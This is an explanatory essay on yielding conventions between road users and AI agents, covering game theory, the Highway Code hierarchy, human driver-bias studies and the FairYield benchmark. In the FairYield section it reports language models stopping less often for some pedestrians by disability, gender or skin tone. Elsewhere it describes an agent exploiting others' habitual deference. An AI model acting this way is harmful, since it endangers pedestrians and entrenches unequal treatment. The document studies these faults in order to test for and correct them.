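The owner of a shared computer system can decide which agent goes first. If nobody decides, a convention can form unplanned, and differences in power affect which one. Suppose the two vehicles at the gap are now a van and a small car. A collision still costs the van driver 10 points, but it now costs the car driver 20. All the other payoffs stay the same.

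The car driver's yield threshold rises from 62% to 18/23, or about 78%. "The car yields" and "the van yields" are both still equilibria, but they are no longer equally likely to become the convention. The economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed a test for such cases, called risk dominance. For each equilibrium, we calculate what each player would lose by being the only one to depart from it, then multiply the two losses. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant.

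| Equilibrium | Car driver's loss from departing | Van driver's loss from departing | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car yields | 18 | 5 | 90 |
| The van yields | 5 | 8 | 40 |

The products correspond to how often each driver would yield to the other if neither knew anything about the other. Suppose each driver's estimate of the chance that the other will yield is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. The car driver then goes in 5/23 of encounters and the van driver in 5/13. The car yields to the van in 90 of every 299 encounters (30%), and the van yields to the car in 40 (13%). In the rest, they crash or both wait. The van therefore goes first in most of the encounters that go smoothly, and drivers who learn from those encounters will expect vans to go first.

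In the mixed equilibrium, by contrast, the driver with more to lose would be the more assertive one. Each driver goes just often enough to make the other indifferent between going and waiting. The van driver's payoffs haven't changed, so the car driver still goes 38% of the time. But the car driver now risks more, and will be indifferent only if the van driver goes just 22% of the time.

This is a poor prediction, because the van driver gains nothing by holding back that often, and small departures from the mixed equilibrium tend to grow. In *Red Queen and Red King Effects in cultural agent-based modeling*, Amadae and Watts (2022) simulated two groups of agents playing hawk-dove. The agents started at the mixed equilibrium and then chose their best reply to what they remembered of the other group. Given enough rounds, one group always ended up asserting and the other yielding.

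### Unequal norms without malice

Such norms can also form between groups with equal power. In *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model*, Axtell, Epstein and Young (2000) simulated agents that met in random pairs to divide something worth 100. Each agent could demand 30, 50 or 70. If their demands added up to more than 100, both got nothing. Agents usually made the demand that would have done best against their recent opponents, but occasionally chose at random.

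Each agent had a light or dark tag that didn't affect its abilities, and agents could take an opponent's tag into account. In one run, agents with the same tag came to split evenly, but when agents with different tags met, the dark agents demanded 70 and the light agents 30.

This pattern began by chance and lasted because of what agents came to expect from each other. A demand for 30 always succeeds. Demanding 50 earns more only if opponents demand 70 less than 40% of the time, and demanding 70 earns more only if they demand 30 more than 43% of the time. A light agent that remembers mostly high demands from dark agents therefore does best to ask for 30, and dark agents learn to expect this. Equal division is the most stable outcome in the very long run, but the simulated societies left a class system so rarely that the researchers could not systematically measure how long it took.

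Bruner (2017), in *Minority (dis)advantage in population games*, shows that a group's size alone can put it at a disadvantage. Members of a small minority often deal with the majority, while most members of the majority seldom meet the minority, so the minority adapts faster. Modest demands are safe, so the minority often learns to make them, and the majority then learns to demand more. In the hawk-dove game, Amadae and Watts found that the majority tended to dominate when the harm from a fight was more than twice the value of the prize, and the minority when it was less. The result also depended on how aggressively the groups behaved when they first met.

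*On the Emergence of Minority Disadvantage* (Mohseni, O'Connor and Rubin, 2019) reports an experiment that looked for the effect in people. In each of 14 sessions, a minority of two participants repeatedly bargained with members of a majority of six, and nobody knew there were groups. Each person demanded either 4 or 6 out of 10. At first the two groups made the lower demand about equally often. In the last 20 of 100 rounds, the minority made it 69% of the time and the majority 50%. With so few sessions, this result is only suggestive.

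Power adds to these effects. In *Power, Bargaining, and Collaboration*, Bruner and O'Connor (2016) modelled senior and junior academics dividing the work and credit for a project. They gave the senior group less to lose if the project failed, more success to begin with, or better rewards for working alone, and each advantage could leave the junior group with less. In *If Evolution Favours Fairness, Why Does Inequality Persist?*, O'Connor points out that the gains can compound, because a better deal today gives a group more power in the next negotiation.

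One member's power can benefit a whole group. LaCroix and O'Connor (2020), in *Power by Association*, simulated two groups of five in which only one agent had anything to fall back on if bargaining failed. The better that agent's fallback, the more often its whole group got the larger share.

To see how this starts, suppose an agent can demand 4, 5 or 6 out of 10, and remembers one opponent who demanded 5 and three who demanded 6. Demanding 4 would have earned it 16. Demanding 5 would have earned only 5 if it got nothing when the two demands exceeded 10. With a fallback worth 4 in those cases, demanding 5 would have earned 5 + 3 × 4 = 17, so the agent demands 5 instead of 4. Its opponents remember this and become more accommodating towards everyone in its group.

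The effect persisted when agents could treat familiar partners as individuals, as long as they judged new partners by their group. For the weaker members, it disappeared only when agents had permanent partners from the start. A driving program that learns to yield to all vans after meeting a few pushily driven ones would be generalising in the same way.

These models show that inequality can arise without prejudice, but they don't show that any particular inequality arose that way. The resulting norms also don't always favour the more powerful party. Handfield and Zollman (2025), in *The Evolution of Scientific Credit*, suggest that fields where senior researchers run large laboratories may come to favour junior authors.

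### Avoiding bullies

Agents that can choose their partners have some protection even without rules. In *Avoiding the Bullies*, Foley, Smead and colleagues (2021) simulated 20 agents that visited one another and played hawk-dove. When the agents were equally powerful, they settled on a convention based on who was visiting, such as "the visitor asserts and the host yields".

The researchers then ranked the agents. When two agents clashed, the higher-ranked one got a payoff, f, and the other got nothing. An agent that yielded to an asserter got 0.4, so once f exceeded 0.4, the top agent preferred a clash to yielding and stopped following the convention. When agents met at random, more of them became bullies as f rose. At around 0.7 the convention collapsed, leaving the top half of the ranking always asserting and the bottom half always yielding.

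When agents could learn whom to visit, the convention survived at every value of f. They stopped visiting the bullies, and no more than about 20% of agents always asserted. Clashes, which made up 31% of encounters when agents met at random, became rare. In another version, where an agent's rank depended on its earnings, bullies lost visitors, income and eventually rank, and then went back to yielding as hosts. Over time, everyone earned about the same.

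Leaving protects the weaker party only if it has somewhere else to go. A buyer can leave a seller who bargains too hard, unless that seller controls the only marketplace. A pedestrian can't choose which car comes round the corner. A cyclist can avoid a road full of lorries, but that means giving up the road, so avoiding the stronger party can itself be a way of yielding.

### The case for letting the stronger party go first

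Someone could defend "vans first" on practical grounds without claiming that van drivers deserve priority. The rule is easy to follow because both drivers can see which vehicle is the van. It also needs little enforcement, because the driver who has to wait is the one who would suffer more in a collision.

The rule can even benefit the driver who always waits. If both drivers would otherwise go half the time, the car driver would average −4.25 points and the van driver −1.75. Under "vans first", both do better, getting −2 and 5. Similarly, in Axtell and colleagues' simulations, agents on the losing side of the class system got 30 when they met the other type, while agents in a society that had not developed a norm averaged only about 25.

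The strength of this argument depends on what would happen without the rule. In the mixed equilibrium, the car driver would average −0.43, which is better than always waiting. If both drivers would otherwise assert at the same rate, "vans first" helps the car driver only if that rate is above about 37%.

Unequal power doesn't guarantee peace, either. Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2017) ran an experiment on bargaining between people with different fighting strengths. When the participants chose their own demands, conflict became more likely as their strengths became more unequal. When a mediator made the proposal instead, the balance of power didn't affect the likelihood of conflict. A power-based convention helps only when both sides know and accept it, and a difference in power may not be enough to make that happen.

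### The same party always pays

Most of this defence supports having a convention but doesn't show that it should be this one. Any rule that always sends exactly one driver through earns the pair a total of 3 points per encounter. Over 100 encounters, the van driver gains 500 points and the car driver loses 200 under "vans first", while each would gain 150 by taking turns. The car driver takes this loss because a collision would hurt the car driver more.

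The rule also rewards people for becoming more dangerous. If two cars would otherwise take turns, a driver who switches to a van gains an average of 3.5 points per encounter with a car, and the other driver loses 3.5. If everyone switches, nobody has priority and collisions may do more damage.

An AI agent that learns from such a street will probably continue the pattern. Recordings would show cars waiting for vans, but not whether the drivers were polite or afraid. A program that controls a van could learn, correctly, that cars nearly always yield, and so drive on without waiting. The next recordings would then show more cars waiting. New agents could pick up the pattern from experienced ones, as they did in Rachum and colleagues' populations. Advice can have the same effect. In the crossing game, one instruction told vehicles to be more assertive because pedestrians had more to lose.

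An agent that maximises its own payoff might exploit its power more than people do. In *The effects of bargaining institution and the 50–50 norm*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) describe a recurring finding that people use a strong bargaining position less than theory predicts, and they found the same in their own experiment. Replacing people with such agents could remove this unwritten restraint.

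### Other rules for the same gap

The van and the car could follow several other rules. The table shows the average points per encounter under each rule, assuming that both drivers follow it perfectly and that each arrives first half the time and has the greater need half the time.

| Rule | Van driver | Car driver | What the rule requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stronger goes first | 5 | −2 | A visible difference in power |
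| First come, first through | 1.5 | 1.5 | Agreement about who arrived first |
| Taking turns | 1.5 | 1.5 | A record of whose turn it is |
| Lottery | 1.5 | 1.5 | A random signal that both can see |
| Greatest need | 1.5 | 1.5 | Honest information about need |
| Whoever can do more harm yields | −2 | 5 | Confidence that the stronger will stop |

"First come, first through" treats the drivers equally only if they rarely misjudge who arrived first. If each is wrong 10% of the time, the van driver averages 0.33 points, as in the earlier example with equal stakes, but the car driver averages −0.57. The car driver still does better than by always waiting, but the pair's total is below zero, compared with 3 under "vans first". If the error rate rises above about 12%, a car driver who seems to have arrived first can no longer be 78% sure that the van will wait, and the rule stops working. The limit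 was 26% when both drivers had 10 points to lose. Where arrival order is hard to judge, a traffic light or a shared record would be better than relying on the drivers.

Taking turns suits agents that meet repeatedly, such as two companies' robots at the same doorway. Strangers have no record of past encounters, though vehicles queuing at each end of a narrow gap could still go through one at a time. A lottery also works for strangers, and Axtell and colleagues note that an equal chance can be used to share something indivisible, such as a bus seat. But neither rule is based on how much each person needs to go first.

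That can be a serious drawback. Suppose one of the two drivers is late in every encounter, each is equally likely to be the late one, and waiting loses the late driver 8 points instead of 2. Each driver then averages zero points if they take turns or draw lots, and 1.5 if the late driver goes first. But anyone can claim to be late, just as software agents can exaggerate the urgency of their tasks.

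The last rule in the table looks as unequal as the first, but it favors the other party. The argument for it is that whoever brings the greater danger to the street should do more to control it, which is based more on responsibility for danger than on equal shares of time.

### The Highway Code's hierarchy

Britain has adopted a version of that rule. On 29 January 2022, *The Highway Code*, its official guide to using the roads, gained a "hierarchy of road users" that puts those most at risk in a collision at the top.

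According to Rule H1 of *The Highway Code*, people in charge of vehicles that can do the most harm "bear the greatest responsibility to take care". The rule applies most strongly to drivers of large vehicles, then to drivers of vans, cars and motorcycles. Cyclists and horse riders have a similar responsibility towards pedestrians. Everyone, including pedestrians, must still consider their own and other people's safety.

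Greater responsibility does not always mean giving way. If the van driver at the gap gives the car driver's losses the same weight as his own, he counts a collision as a loss of 30 points in total, and his yield threshold rises from 62% to 33/36, or about 92%. If the car driver does the same, her threshold is also about 92%. Their thresholds differed only because each driver ignored the other's losses. Weighing both drivers' losses equally removes the van's advantage, but they still need a rule for who goes first.

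Under Rules H2 and H3 of the *Highway Code*, drivers should give way to pedestrians who are crossing or waiting to cross a side road that the driver is turning into or out of, and should not cut across cyclists who are going straight ahead. Because these rules use the word "should", breaking them isn't an offence in itself, although courts can use a breach as evidence when deciding who was liable. Drivers "MUST" give way to pedestrians already on a zebra crossing, which makes it a legal requirement.

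Many drivers don't follow the side-road rule. Transport Scotland's *Evaluation Findings* reports that drivers gave priority to people walking across side roads in fewer than half of the interactions observed. O'Toole, Christie and Poulter (2025) note in *Driver compliance with the 2022 UK highway code rule on giving way* that publicity for the change was limited. But 78% of the people Transport Scotland surveyed knew the rule, so ignorance probably isn't the whole explanation.

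The earlier calculations suggest that a pedestrian who would lose 100 points in a collision, as the cyclist would, should step out only if the driver is more than 95% likely to stop. If fewer than half of drivers stop, careful pedestrians will wait until they see the car slow down. Drivers then learn that pedestrians wait, and have less reason to slow down. So a rule that reverses the risk-dominant convention needs support from enforcement, street design or vehicles that reliably follow the rule. Self-driving cars could help by slowing early enough for a pedestrian to see that they will stop.

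### Telling legitimate deference from deference to power

An agent sometimes has good reason to yield to a powerful party. Drivers make way for an ambulance because someone may die if it is late, and they would have the same reason if it were as light as a bicycle. A useful test is whether the reason for yielding would remain if the other party could not harm or punish anyone. It would not remain for drivers who let a pushy van driver take a gap in traffic only because they fear a collision.

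The reason for yielding to a party must also apply to what that party wants. A surgeon's expertise is a good reason to defer to her judgement about an operation, but it doesn't entitle her to a parking space. An ambulance returning empty to its station has to wait in traffic like everyone else. The same applies to an agent with "senior" in its name, which may know more than other agents about one task and nothing about another.

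Other people should be able to check the party's claim to priority and hold it responsible for abusing that claim. Sirens and uniforms help at the time, and records help afterwards. The rule should also be acceptable to someone who doesn't know which side of it they will be on. Most people would accept priority for ambulances because anyone may need one. Far fewer would accept "vans first" if they might be driving the car every time and the drivers could take turns instead.

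These criteria can conflict. A parent rushing an injured child to hospital in an ordinary car has as good a reason for priority as an ambulance does, but other drivers can't verify the emergency. If an agent gives way to everyone who claims an emergency, people will take advantage, and if it demands proof, it will sometimes delay someone who needs help. The agent could give way on weak evidence when waiting would do little harm, and ask for stronger evidence when yielding would hurt somebody else.

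Lawful authority is easier to check than need, but a lawful rule can still be unfair. LaCroix and O'Connor introduce their model with the example of segregation rules in the United States that required Black passengers to sit at the back of the bus. The rules were clear and enforced, but they gave one group the worse seats every time, for no reason the group could be expected to accept. An agent should normally obey a police officer directing traffic, whose orders serve everyone on the road and last a few minutes. Legal backing is a weaker reason to obey a rule that permanently ranks one group below another.

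If the better-informed agent always decides, the other may never get the practice it needs to improve. That may be worth accepting during surgery, but routine tasks leave more room for taking turns.

Fairness can also conflict with immediate safety. If a loaded lorry can no longer stop in time, everyone should get out of its way, even if its driver approached too fast and has no right to go first. A weaker party who yields to avoid being hurt is acting sensibly, not endorsing the norm. The stronger party can challenge the norm at much less risk. At the gap, a van driver who stops and clearly waves the car through gives up 7 points, while a car driver who refuses to yield risks losing 20.

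One courteous van won't change what car drivers expect of other vans, but a company that controls thousands of vehicles might. In Nautilus' *Minority Groups Lose When They Collaborate with Power*, O'Connor recommends explicit social rules that stop such inequalities from mattering. Such a rule could require every vehicle in a fleet to ignore another vehicle's size when deciding whose turn it is, and to consider it only when deciding how much room to leave.

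## Do driving models repeat people's unequal yielding to pedestrians?

Drivers may yield more readily to some pedestrians than to others, even when the danger and the right of way are the same. A car that learns from human driving could pick up this habit, and so could one that relies on a language model trained on human writing. But the evidence that human drivers yield unequally is less settled than the best-known results suggest.

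### Race at the crosswalk

Goddard, Kahn and Adkins (2014), in *Racial Bias in Driver Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks*, ran an experiment at a marked crosswalk in Portland, Oregon. Three Black and three White men in their twenties, with similar builds and identical clothes, took turns waiting at the kerb until a driver let them cross. Over 88 crossings, the Black men waited an average of 9.8 seconds, 32% longer than the White men's average of 7.4. About two cars passed a Black man before a driver stopped, compared with one for a White man.

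The first driver to arrive stopped in 49% of the Black men's crossings and 56% of the White men's, a gap that could be due to chance. At least two cars passed without stopping in 45% of the Black men's crossings and 22% of the White men's. This difference was clearer, perhaps because drivers copied the car ahead. Oregon law required drivers to stop only once a pedestrian had stepped into the crosswalk, so the experiment measured courtesy rather than obedience to the law.

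Each man made about 15 crossings, but the statistical tests treated all 88 crossings as independent. If one of the Black men had happened to look less eager to cross, drivers' response to him would have appeared in the results as a racial difference.

A larger study by much the same team had mixed results. *Racial Bias in Drivers' Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks* (Kahn, McMahon and colleagues, 2017) reports observations at another Portland intersection before and after the city painted a crosswalk and put up signs. Before the change, a car stopped in 19% of 319 trials, and waiting times did not differ by race. Afterwards, a car stopped in 97% of 409 trials. The first car stopped for 59% of White pedestrians and 49% of Black pedestrians, but waiting times again did not differ significantly, at 8.6 seconds for Black men and 7.8 for White men. The earlier figure of 32% is therefore a poor general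 estimate.

The follow-up also found a difference in where cars stopped, which a record of only whether each car yielded would not show. The city had painted a line about ten feet before the crosswalk to keep cars back. Drivers stopped past that line for 71% of Black men and 48% of White men.

Results from Las Vegas are also mixed. In Coughenour, Clark and colleagues' *Examining racial bias as a potential factor in pedestrian crashes* (2017), one Black woman and one White woman crossed at two crosswalks, one in a high-income area and one in a low-income area. At the high-income crosswalk, more cars drove through while the Black woman was in the road, but drivers were less likely to yield to the White woman while she waited at the kerb. Denning reports in *The Role of Race—and Brain Science—in Pedestrian Fatalities* that there was no significant racial difference at the low-income crosswalk.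 With only one woman of each race, the experiment cannot separate the effect of race from that of other differences between them.

### Do drivers of expensive cars yield less?

For *Higher social class predicts increased unethical behavior*, Piff, Stancato and colleagues (2012) had an observer at a marked crosswalk in California grade 152 cars from 1 to 5 by make, age and appearance, and note whether each yielded to a waiting pedestrian. About 35% of drivers failed to yield, and those in higher-status cars failed more often. But only 5 cars were in the lowest grade and 13 in the highest.

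Larger studies have not found this pattern. Jung, Smeets and colleagues (2023), in *Social Status and Unethical Behavior*, returned to Berkeley, the site of the original study, and found no link between a car's price and whether it stopped. In 394 crossings, about 44% of both cheap and expensive cars failed to stop, according to the University of Amsterdam (2023). Greitemeyer (2023), in *The relationship between social class and unethical and prosocial (traffic) behavior*, observed 374 drivers at a marked crosswalk in Austria and 365 at an unmarked crossing, and found no link at either.

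Coughenour, Abelar and colleagues (2020), in *Estimated car cost as a predictor of driver yielding behaviors for pedestrians*, observed 461 cars at two Las Vegas crosswalks. Of these, 28% yielded, and the odds of yielding fell by about 3% for every extra $1,000 of the car's value. If one car had a 28% chance of yielding, a car worth $10,000 more would have about a 22% chance. Drivers yielded to 31% of White pedestrians and 25% of others, but this difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the car's value, the pedestrian's gender, and the tendency of cars at the same crossing to behave alike.

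The failed replications deserve more weight than the original study because they were larger and the researchers had registered their plans in advance. But all of these studies concern the driver's wealth. Every car in a company's fleet has the same software, so the question for a driving model is whether it treats pedestrians differently based on their apparent wealth, race or gender.

### The same scene with one trait changed

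Some researchers want to use language models to make driving decisions because the models' general knowledge might help in situations nobody programmed for. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces FairYield, a benchmark that tests whether such models yield equally to different pedestrians.

The researchers started with 23,812 street images, each with one labelled pedestrian, and selected 3,346 in which the pedestrian was close to the car and about to cross. A model that can process images described each scene in up to five sentences. They then removed any mention of gender and dropped descriptions that implied the car had to stop, which left 3,157 scenes.

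For the first test, they added one or two traits to each description, such as "female", "Muslim" or "wheelchair user". The versions of a scene were otherwise identical, so any difference in a model's answers had to come from the added words. They asked the model whether the car should stop and recorded whether it gave "yes" or "no" the higher probability.

| Model | Typical stop rate | Effect of the added trait |
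|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | About 70% | 61% for "female" and 92% with no gender given; 10% for "paralysed" |
| Llama-3.1 | Almost 100% | 95% for "paralysed"; at least 99.6% for every other disability label |
| Mistral | Almost 100% | 98% for "female" and 97% for "male"; lower for several disability and age labels |
| GPT-4o | Almost 100% | Mostly not significant; about half a point higher for "Jewish" than for "Muslim", "Christian" or "Sikh" |

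Qwen-3's answers also varied significantly with the pedestrian's ethnicity, religion, age, skin tone and wealth, although the paper doesn't give the model's stop rates for rich and poor pedestrians. Stop rates were especially low for some combinations of gender with disability, ethnicity or age.

The differences for Qwen-3 are too large and too numerous to be chance. GPT-4o's half-point difference amounts to about 16 of the 3,157 scenes, and with so many pairs of labels compared, a few small differences would probably look significant by chance.

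Stop rates can also exaggerate or hide a label's influence. If a label lowers the probability of "yes" from 52% to 48%, the recorded decision changes from stopping to going. If it lowers the probability from 99% to 60%, the decision stays the same, so Llama's steady results don't prove that it ignored the labels. But a car that acted on the more likely answer would treat people as unequally as the stop rates suggest.

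The result for "paralysed" may reflect a dangerous forecasting error rather than contempt for disabled people. The scenes describe someone about to cross, and a model might infer that a paralysed person won't step into the road. That doesn't easily explain why Qwen-3 also had some of its lowest stop rates for pedestrians described as nonspeaking or as having ADHD. The extra words themselves don't explain the low rates either, because Qwen-3 stopped most often for pedestrians with labels such as "able-bodied" and "nondisabled".

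### Tests on images

Photographs that differ only in the pedestrian's race or gender are hard to find, so Yoldas and colleagues gave image-reading models what they call a self-consistency test. They asked each model whether the pedestrian intended to cross and whether the car had to stop for the pedestrian to cross safely. If the model answered yes to both, they asked it separately whether the car should stop and what the pedestrian's gender, ethnicity and other traits were. A consistent model should answer that the car should stop for all of these pedestrians.

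| Model | Typical stop rate | Examples of differences, by the trait the model perceived |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-VL | 30% | Women 35%, men 28% |
| SPHINX | 15% | Black and Southeast Asian 20%; White, East Asian and Hispanic 10% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL | 8% | Fair white skin 7%, brown 6%, very dark 0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 1% | Indian 50%, most other groups below 4% |

GPT-4o refused to guess people's traits, so the researchers had to leave it out.

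The low stopping rates are more alarming than the differences between groups, because no group of pedestrians would be safe with LLaVA-NeXT. It almost never stopped, even right after classifying a stop as necessary.

The differences are harder to interpret than those in the text test. Suppose a model tends to label people in dim photographs as dark-skinned and is also less likely to stop in dim photographs. It would then stop less often for people it labels dark-skinned, even if skin tone had no effect on its decision. Yoldas and colleagues acknowledge that the scene may influence this test. They say Qwen-2.5-VL's stop rate rises as skin gets lighter, but the rate was higher for brown skin than for medium.

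### Copying people is only one explanation

If the models had simply absorbed the habits of human drivers, their biases should point the same way as people's. Often they don't:

| Pedestrian | Human drivers | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Black or dark-skinned | Less courteous in some US experiments, no different in others | Qwen-2.5-VL stopped less often, SPHINX more often |
| Female | First car stopped more often than for men at the marked Portland crosswalk (61% and 51%) | Qwen-3 stopped less often, Mistral and Qwen-3-VL more often |
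| Disabled | Yielded more often to someone with a cane | Text models stopped less often for some disabilities |

The result for people with a cane comes from a 1992 experiment by Harrell, which Goddard and colleagues cite. Using a cane is not the same as being paralyzed, but disability was the most consistent source of bias across the text models, and the human evidence suggests a bias in the opposite direction. The models could have learned stereotypes from text unrelated to driving, or inferred poorly what a pedestrian would do.

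Except for GPT-4o, the models were small, with roughly 7 to 13 billion parameters, partly because a car might have to run its model on board. All were general-purpose models, and the researchers didn't test any self-driving car's software. A single image or description also leaves out most of the information a car would have about speed and movement, and a camera image can't show that someone has ADHD.

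Gender and skin tone are easier to see, and a system that turns images into text may include them in that text. When the researchers prepared their scenes, the model that wrote the descriptions mentioned the pedestrian's gender 258 times without being asked to.

A car could also yield unequally without relying on stereotypes. In the crossing game described earlier, the vehicle did better by pressing on when the pedestrian was more than 75% likely to yield. Suppose people in one group wait for cars 80% of the time, because drivers seldom stop for them, and people in another group wait 70% of the time. A car that predicts both rates correctly and maximizes its own payoff will always drive on past the first group and always stop for the second. A 10-point difference in how often people wait becomes a 100-point difference in how often the car stops for them, and the first group will learn to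 wait even more.

### A car cannot yield to someone it doesn't detect

A car has to detect a pedestrian before it can yield. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran eight pedestrian-detection programs on 8,311 street images. On average, the programs missed 44% of children and 24% of adults, probably in part because children take up less of the image. They missed 37% of women and 33% of men at night, but the rates were almost equal by day.

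They missed about 30% of both light-skinned and dark-skinned people, but the evidence on skin tone conflicts. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that detection was less precise for darker-skinned people in low light.

In their own test, on almost 195,000 pedestrians in 31 European cities, Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that detection also depended on posture. Detectors were more likely to miss people whose legs were straight and close together, as when someone stands waiting, and people seen from the side, as when someone crosses in front of the car. Hiding a person's lower body impaired detection more than hiding the head or upper body.

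The size of the gap between groups is a poor way to choose a detector, because a detector with a larger gap can still be much safer for children. In the test by Li and colleagues, a detector called CSP missed 50% of children and 38% of adults, a gap of about 13 points. Cascade R-CNN had a larger gap, about 21 points, but it missed only 27% of children and 5% of adults.

If a car stopped for every pedestrian that Cascade R-CNN detected in a single image, it would stop for 95% of adults and 73% of children, even though this rule treats them equally. Real cars take many images and often have other sensors, so they should eventually detect most of the people they miss at first, but a car that detects a child a second late has less room to brake.

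### Hiding traits, fixing the rule and checking the results

Yoldas and colleagues suggest removing personal traits from the model's input because the models tended to stop more often without this information, although Mistral stopped slightly less often when the text gave no gender. They also suggest adjusting the model's internal activity to reduce the influence of traits, but they tested neither remedy.

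Removing every clue to a pedestrian's gender from a video is harder than deleting the word "female" from a sentence. Some traits also matter for safety. A pedestrian with a white cane may not see the car, and a child may run. A car could use such information to slow down earlier or wait longer, but should never use it as a reason not to yield.

Another remedy is to replace the model's decision with a fixed rule that makes the car stop for anyone waiting at a marked crosswalk whenever it can brake in time. Goddard and colleagues similarly recommend, for human drivers, signals that pedestrians can switch on to make stopping mandatory. A fixed rule would also prevent the car from driving past people just because they usually wait.

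The rule for a self-driving car should set how far back it stops and how long it waits before moving off, as well as whether it stops. After the city marked the crosswalk in Portland, a driver stopped for nearly every pedestrian, but drivers still stopped closer to Black pedestrians. Away from crosswalks, it is less clear who should go first, so a fixed rule is harder to write and the model may still have to judge.

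Companies also need to check the results, since neither remedy helps a pedestrian whom the car hasn't detected. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as Portland's (59% versus 49%) at the usual significance level, auditors would need about 390 crossings per group. For a gap between 98% and 97%, they would need about 3,800 per group.

A large fleet could record that many, but the company would have to sort strangers by race or disability to compare them. GPT-4o's refusal showed that a model that declines to do this, even for good reasons, is harder to audit. Auditors could avoid guessing strangers' race by sending matched volunteers to cross in front of the cars, as the researchers did in Portland.

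## How can one test whether an agent asserts and defers at the right times?

Crash records and agreement rates can't show whether an agent asserts and defers at the right times, because an agent that always waits never crashes and a negotiator that accepts every offer always gets a deal. A better test checks separately whether the agent wrongly predicts if the other party will yield, uses the wrong threshold for yielding, or follows an unfair norm, because each fault needs a different fix.

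### Testing the forecast

The simplest tool is a reliability table. The tester groups the agent's forecasts of how likely others are to yield into bands, such as 60–70%, and checks whether the share who yielded in each band roughly matches the forecast. *Comparison of Model Output Statistics and Neural Networks to Postprocess Wind Gusts* (2024) applies the same method to weather forecasts.

The Brier score reduces the forecasts to one number. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the other party yielded and 0 if not. Lower is better, and a forecaster can't expect to improve the score by reporting anything but its honest estimate. As *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) explains, the score has three parts:

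Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is the average squared gap between the forecasts and the observed frequencies, so zero is perfect. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate encounters where others usually yield from encounters where they usually don't. Uncertainty depends only on how often others yield overall.

Suppose four agents make forecasts for the earlier equal mix of patient drivers, who yield 90% of the time, and pushy ones, who yield 30% of the time:

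| Forecast for patient drivers | Forecast for pushy drivers | Brier score | Points lost per encounter at the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 0.150 | 0 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 | 1.85 |
| 60% | 30% | 0.195 | 1.85 |
| 65% | 55% | 0.213 | 0 |

The agent in the second row is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution. The agent in the third row has a better Brier score than the one in the fourth but makes worse decisions, because its error puts its estimates for patient drivers just below the 62% threshold. A tester therefore needs to know how the errors affect decisions as well as how large they are.

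The agent's most important forecast is how likely the other party is to yield if the agent goes, but this can be checked only against logged encounters in which the agent went. Suppose an agent believes that cyclists would yield 40% of the time, when the true figure is 85%, so it always waits for them. Its log will then contain nothing that contradicts its belief. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) describes the same problem in markets that choose actions based on forecasts. Forecasts about the rejected actions can't be scored properly, so every action needs some chance of being chosen.

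In a simulator, the tester can provide that chance by overriding the agent at random. If the tester makes the agent go in one out of every 20 encounters in which it would have waited, 2,000 such encounters give 100 observations, plenty to tell 85% from 40%. Choosing the overrides at random also keeps hidden cues from distorting the result. On a public road, nobody should force a car into a gap where the agent predicts a clash, so these forecasts will be less well tested there.

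### Measuring over-assertion and over-deference

Regret is the average payoff of the best available choice minus that of the agent's choice. Under the earlier formula for the gap, 13q − 8, the agent's regret is 2.4 points per encounter if it defers to a partner who yields 80% of the time whatever the agent does, and 2.8 points if it asserts itself against one who yields 40% of the time.

An average "assertiveness" score hides both errors. Each of these agents meets the two partners equally often:

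| Agent | Goes against the 80% partner | Goes against the 40% partner | Average assertiveness | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses well | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1.3 |
| Gets it backwards | 0% | 100% | 50% | 2.6 |

*Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* reports scores of this kind for ten small and medium-sized language models. In Chicken, the 3- and 30-billion-parameter versions of IBM's Granite model never asserted and each scored about 87 out of 100, while the 8-billion version asserted in 96% of rounds and scored 70. But each match was a single round against an unknown opponent, so the test measured the models' habits rather than their judgement. The 8-billion version would have outscored the other two against opponents that always yielded.

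When the tester controls the partner, it is better to calculate regret from the partner's known yielding rate than from the outcome of each encounter. Going against the partner that yields 80% of the time scores either 5 or −10, so measuring the average score to within half a point would take about 550 encounters.

Regret also depends on whose payoffs count. If both drivers' payoffs count equally, going against the 80% partner loses the pair 2.2 points, so the same decision can be right or wrong depending on whose payoffs are included.

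To find the threshold an agent actually uses, the tester can plot how often it goes at each value of its own forecast. If it switches from waiting to going when the forecast reaches about 85%, it is acting as if it would lose 30 points in a collision instead of 10.

Some agents have no consistent threshold and fail to act on what they know. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, had three language models play repeated two-action games against opponents with fixed strategies. They trained simple statistical read-outs to estimate the opponent's strategy from each model's internal activity. Choosing the best reply to that estimate would have done better than the model's own play in about 95% of games. The models also made too little use of the estimates they stated in words. They tended to favour one action's letter over the other's, so a test should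 swap the names of the actions.

Negotiating agents have similar trouble. In *Who Should Know What?* (2026), a buyer agent accepted a price of $55 for something worth $41.40 to it, even though it had worked out the loss in its private reasoning and concluded that it should reject the offer. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues found that agents modelled the other side's preferences accurately but did not reliably get better deals as a result, so better forecasts would not help such agents much.

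The same check is possible for driving models. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) altered such models' internal predictions of nearby vehicles, and the planned path changed in about 60% of cases. The other 40% may not all be failures, because some predictions may not have mattered for the plan.

### Swap tests

A tester can look for an unfair norm by changing who the parties are while keeping the legitimate claim fixed. If the other vehicle arrived first, it should get its turn whether it is a van or a small car. FairYield did this for pedestrians by adding traits to otherwise identical scenes.

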